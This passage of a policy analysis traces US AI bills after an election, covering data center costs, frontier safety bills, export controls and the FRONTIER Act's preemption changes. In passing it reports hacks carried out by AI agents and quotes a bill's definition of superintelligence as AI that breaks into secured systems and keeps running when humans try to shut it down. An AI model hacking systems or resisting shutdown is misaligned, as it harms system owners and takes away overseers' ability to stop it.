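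| No Harm Data Centers Act | Make data centers pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure | Representative Greg Landsman introduced it in April |
| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act | Require disclosure of energy and water use, and tie tax benefits to efficiency | Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July |
| FRONTIER Act | Require risk assessments, audits and incident reports from frontier developers | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
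| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal safety agency exists | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut systems down | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist | Representative Ro Khanna plans to introduce it |
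| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Let people sue over hacking by AI agents | Proposed, with no reported vote |

The measure that advanced furthest after the election dealt with electricity bills and permits. The Senate took it up six days after the election, while none of the frontier bills had a reported floor vote by early December. This fits the rival argument, but the measure also had bipartisan support, and permitting changes can appeal both to companies that want to build and to customers who don't want to pay for the construction. There is no report that a frontier bill lost its place to this one.

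Congress also spent much of November on export controls, which had hardly featured in the campaign. A scandal over sales of the chipmaker Nvidia's products to China led members of both parties to seek stricter controls in the annual defense bill. House leaders of both parties supported adding some, according to Lau and colleagues. An unexpected scandal can apparently get more attention from legislators in a month than a frontier bill gets in a session.

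### Hacking incidents and direct concern

Some of the pressure for frontier bills came from a series of hacks by AI agents, including the Hugging Face incident in July, rather than from data centers. The hacks gave legislators a reason to worry about powerful models directly. Crowell & Moring connects several proposals with those breaches. Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act, for example, would have a federal standards agency write rules for using agents securely.

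The Sanders–Casar bill also seems to reflect the summer's hacks. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems without authorization and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. A legislator could easily have drawn those criteria from news of the hacks, but not from concerns about data centers' noise or water use.

The incidents can't explain how the FRONTIER Act began, because Obernolte and Trahan published a draft on June 4, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports the draft's thresholds for catastrophic risk. They match those in SB 53, so the bill more likely grew out of state frontier laws than out of concern about hacking or data centers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for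 advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors spoke of catastrophic risk, clear rules for developers and American leadership in AI when they introduced the final version.

Direct concern also gave some members a reason to organize. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Public fear for humankind's future hadn't risen noticeably over the previous year, so the incidents may have affected legislators more than voters.

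### Politicians who join the two causes

Voters who object to data centers can still help frontier bills if they elect people who care about both issues. The clearest case is William Lawrence of Michigan, who campaigned against local data centers and wants a pause in AI development.

Michigan also elected Abdul El-Sayed to the Senate. He based his AI proposals on the Sanders–Casar bill and added a ban on AI systems that design more capable ones. He wants an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of breaches. According to White, a conservative AI group spent just over $1 million supporting his opponent.

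Casar described the result as an early tremor of an AI "earthquake" in politics. He said that House Democrats must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires," which blames the same people for layoffs and the risk of catastrophe. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia similarly said in his victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own technology could cause human extinction. Both men direct the anger at rich companies, which avoids the incompetence objection.

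Such speeches may change what politicians ask for, though their effect on what voters want is unknown. A senator who has told supporters that AI billionaires threaten their jobs and their lives will find it awkward to vote against supervising those billionaires' most powerful models. Linking the two threats could also make frontier bills harder to pass, because Republicans such as Obernolte, who support safety rules for a few large developers, have less reason to join a campaign that attacks billionaires or calls for a pause in development.

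### The new preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

The election's clearest effect on a frontier bill concerns state law. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Safety groups objected at once, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads in her state, Massachusetts. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the override.

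The bill that she and Obernolte introduced on July 23 was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, it spared state protections for minors, rules for companies and people who use AI, and laws that apply to everyone. Parents could have kept most of what they wanted, but states would have lost most of their power to write new frontier laws. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill would have imposed federal safety duties in place of those state laws.

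On November 19, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill with "floor preemption," meaning that it would override only state laws that were less protective than the federal law. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

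The timing suggests that the election mattered. Trahan had faced criticism of preemption since the spring or early summer, but her July bill still limited new state frontier laws. She offered the floor only after Democrats had won the House and no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill there. Data centers may have helped Democrats win, but so did Trump's unpopularity and the cost of living. The evidence therefore supports the view that everyday distrust affected the bill indirectly, but it can't show how much.

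The new version may also be less likely to become law. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Trump, who has himself tried to override state AI laws, can veto any bill that passes. The sponsors will also have to reintroduce their bills, which lapse when this Congress ends in January.

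Democrats have not settled who would handle such a bill either. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority. On December 1, Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. A committee devoted to AI could hold regular hearings on frontier bills, but it could also focus on data centers instead.

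States may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, and these states could pass stricter frontier laws than the federal one if it sets only a minimum standard. In Utah, federal rules would override the safety plans and 15-day reporting deadline in Fiefia's bill if those turned out to be weaker, but the bill's protections for children would probably survive. The outcome depends on who decides which law is "more protective," and Trahan's summary leaves that open to a long court dispute.
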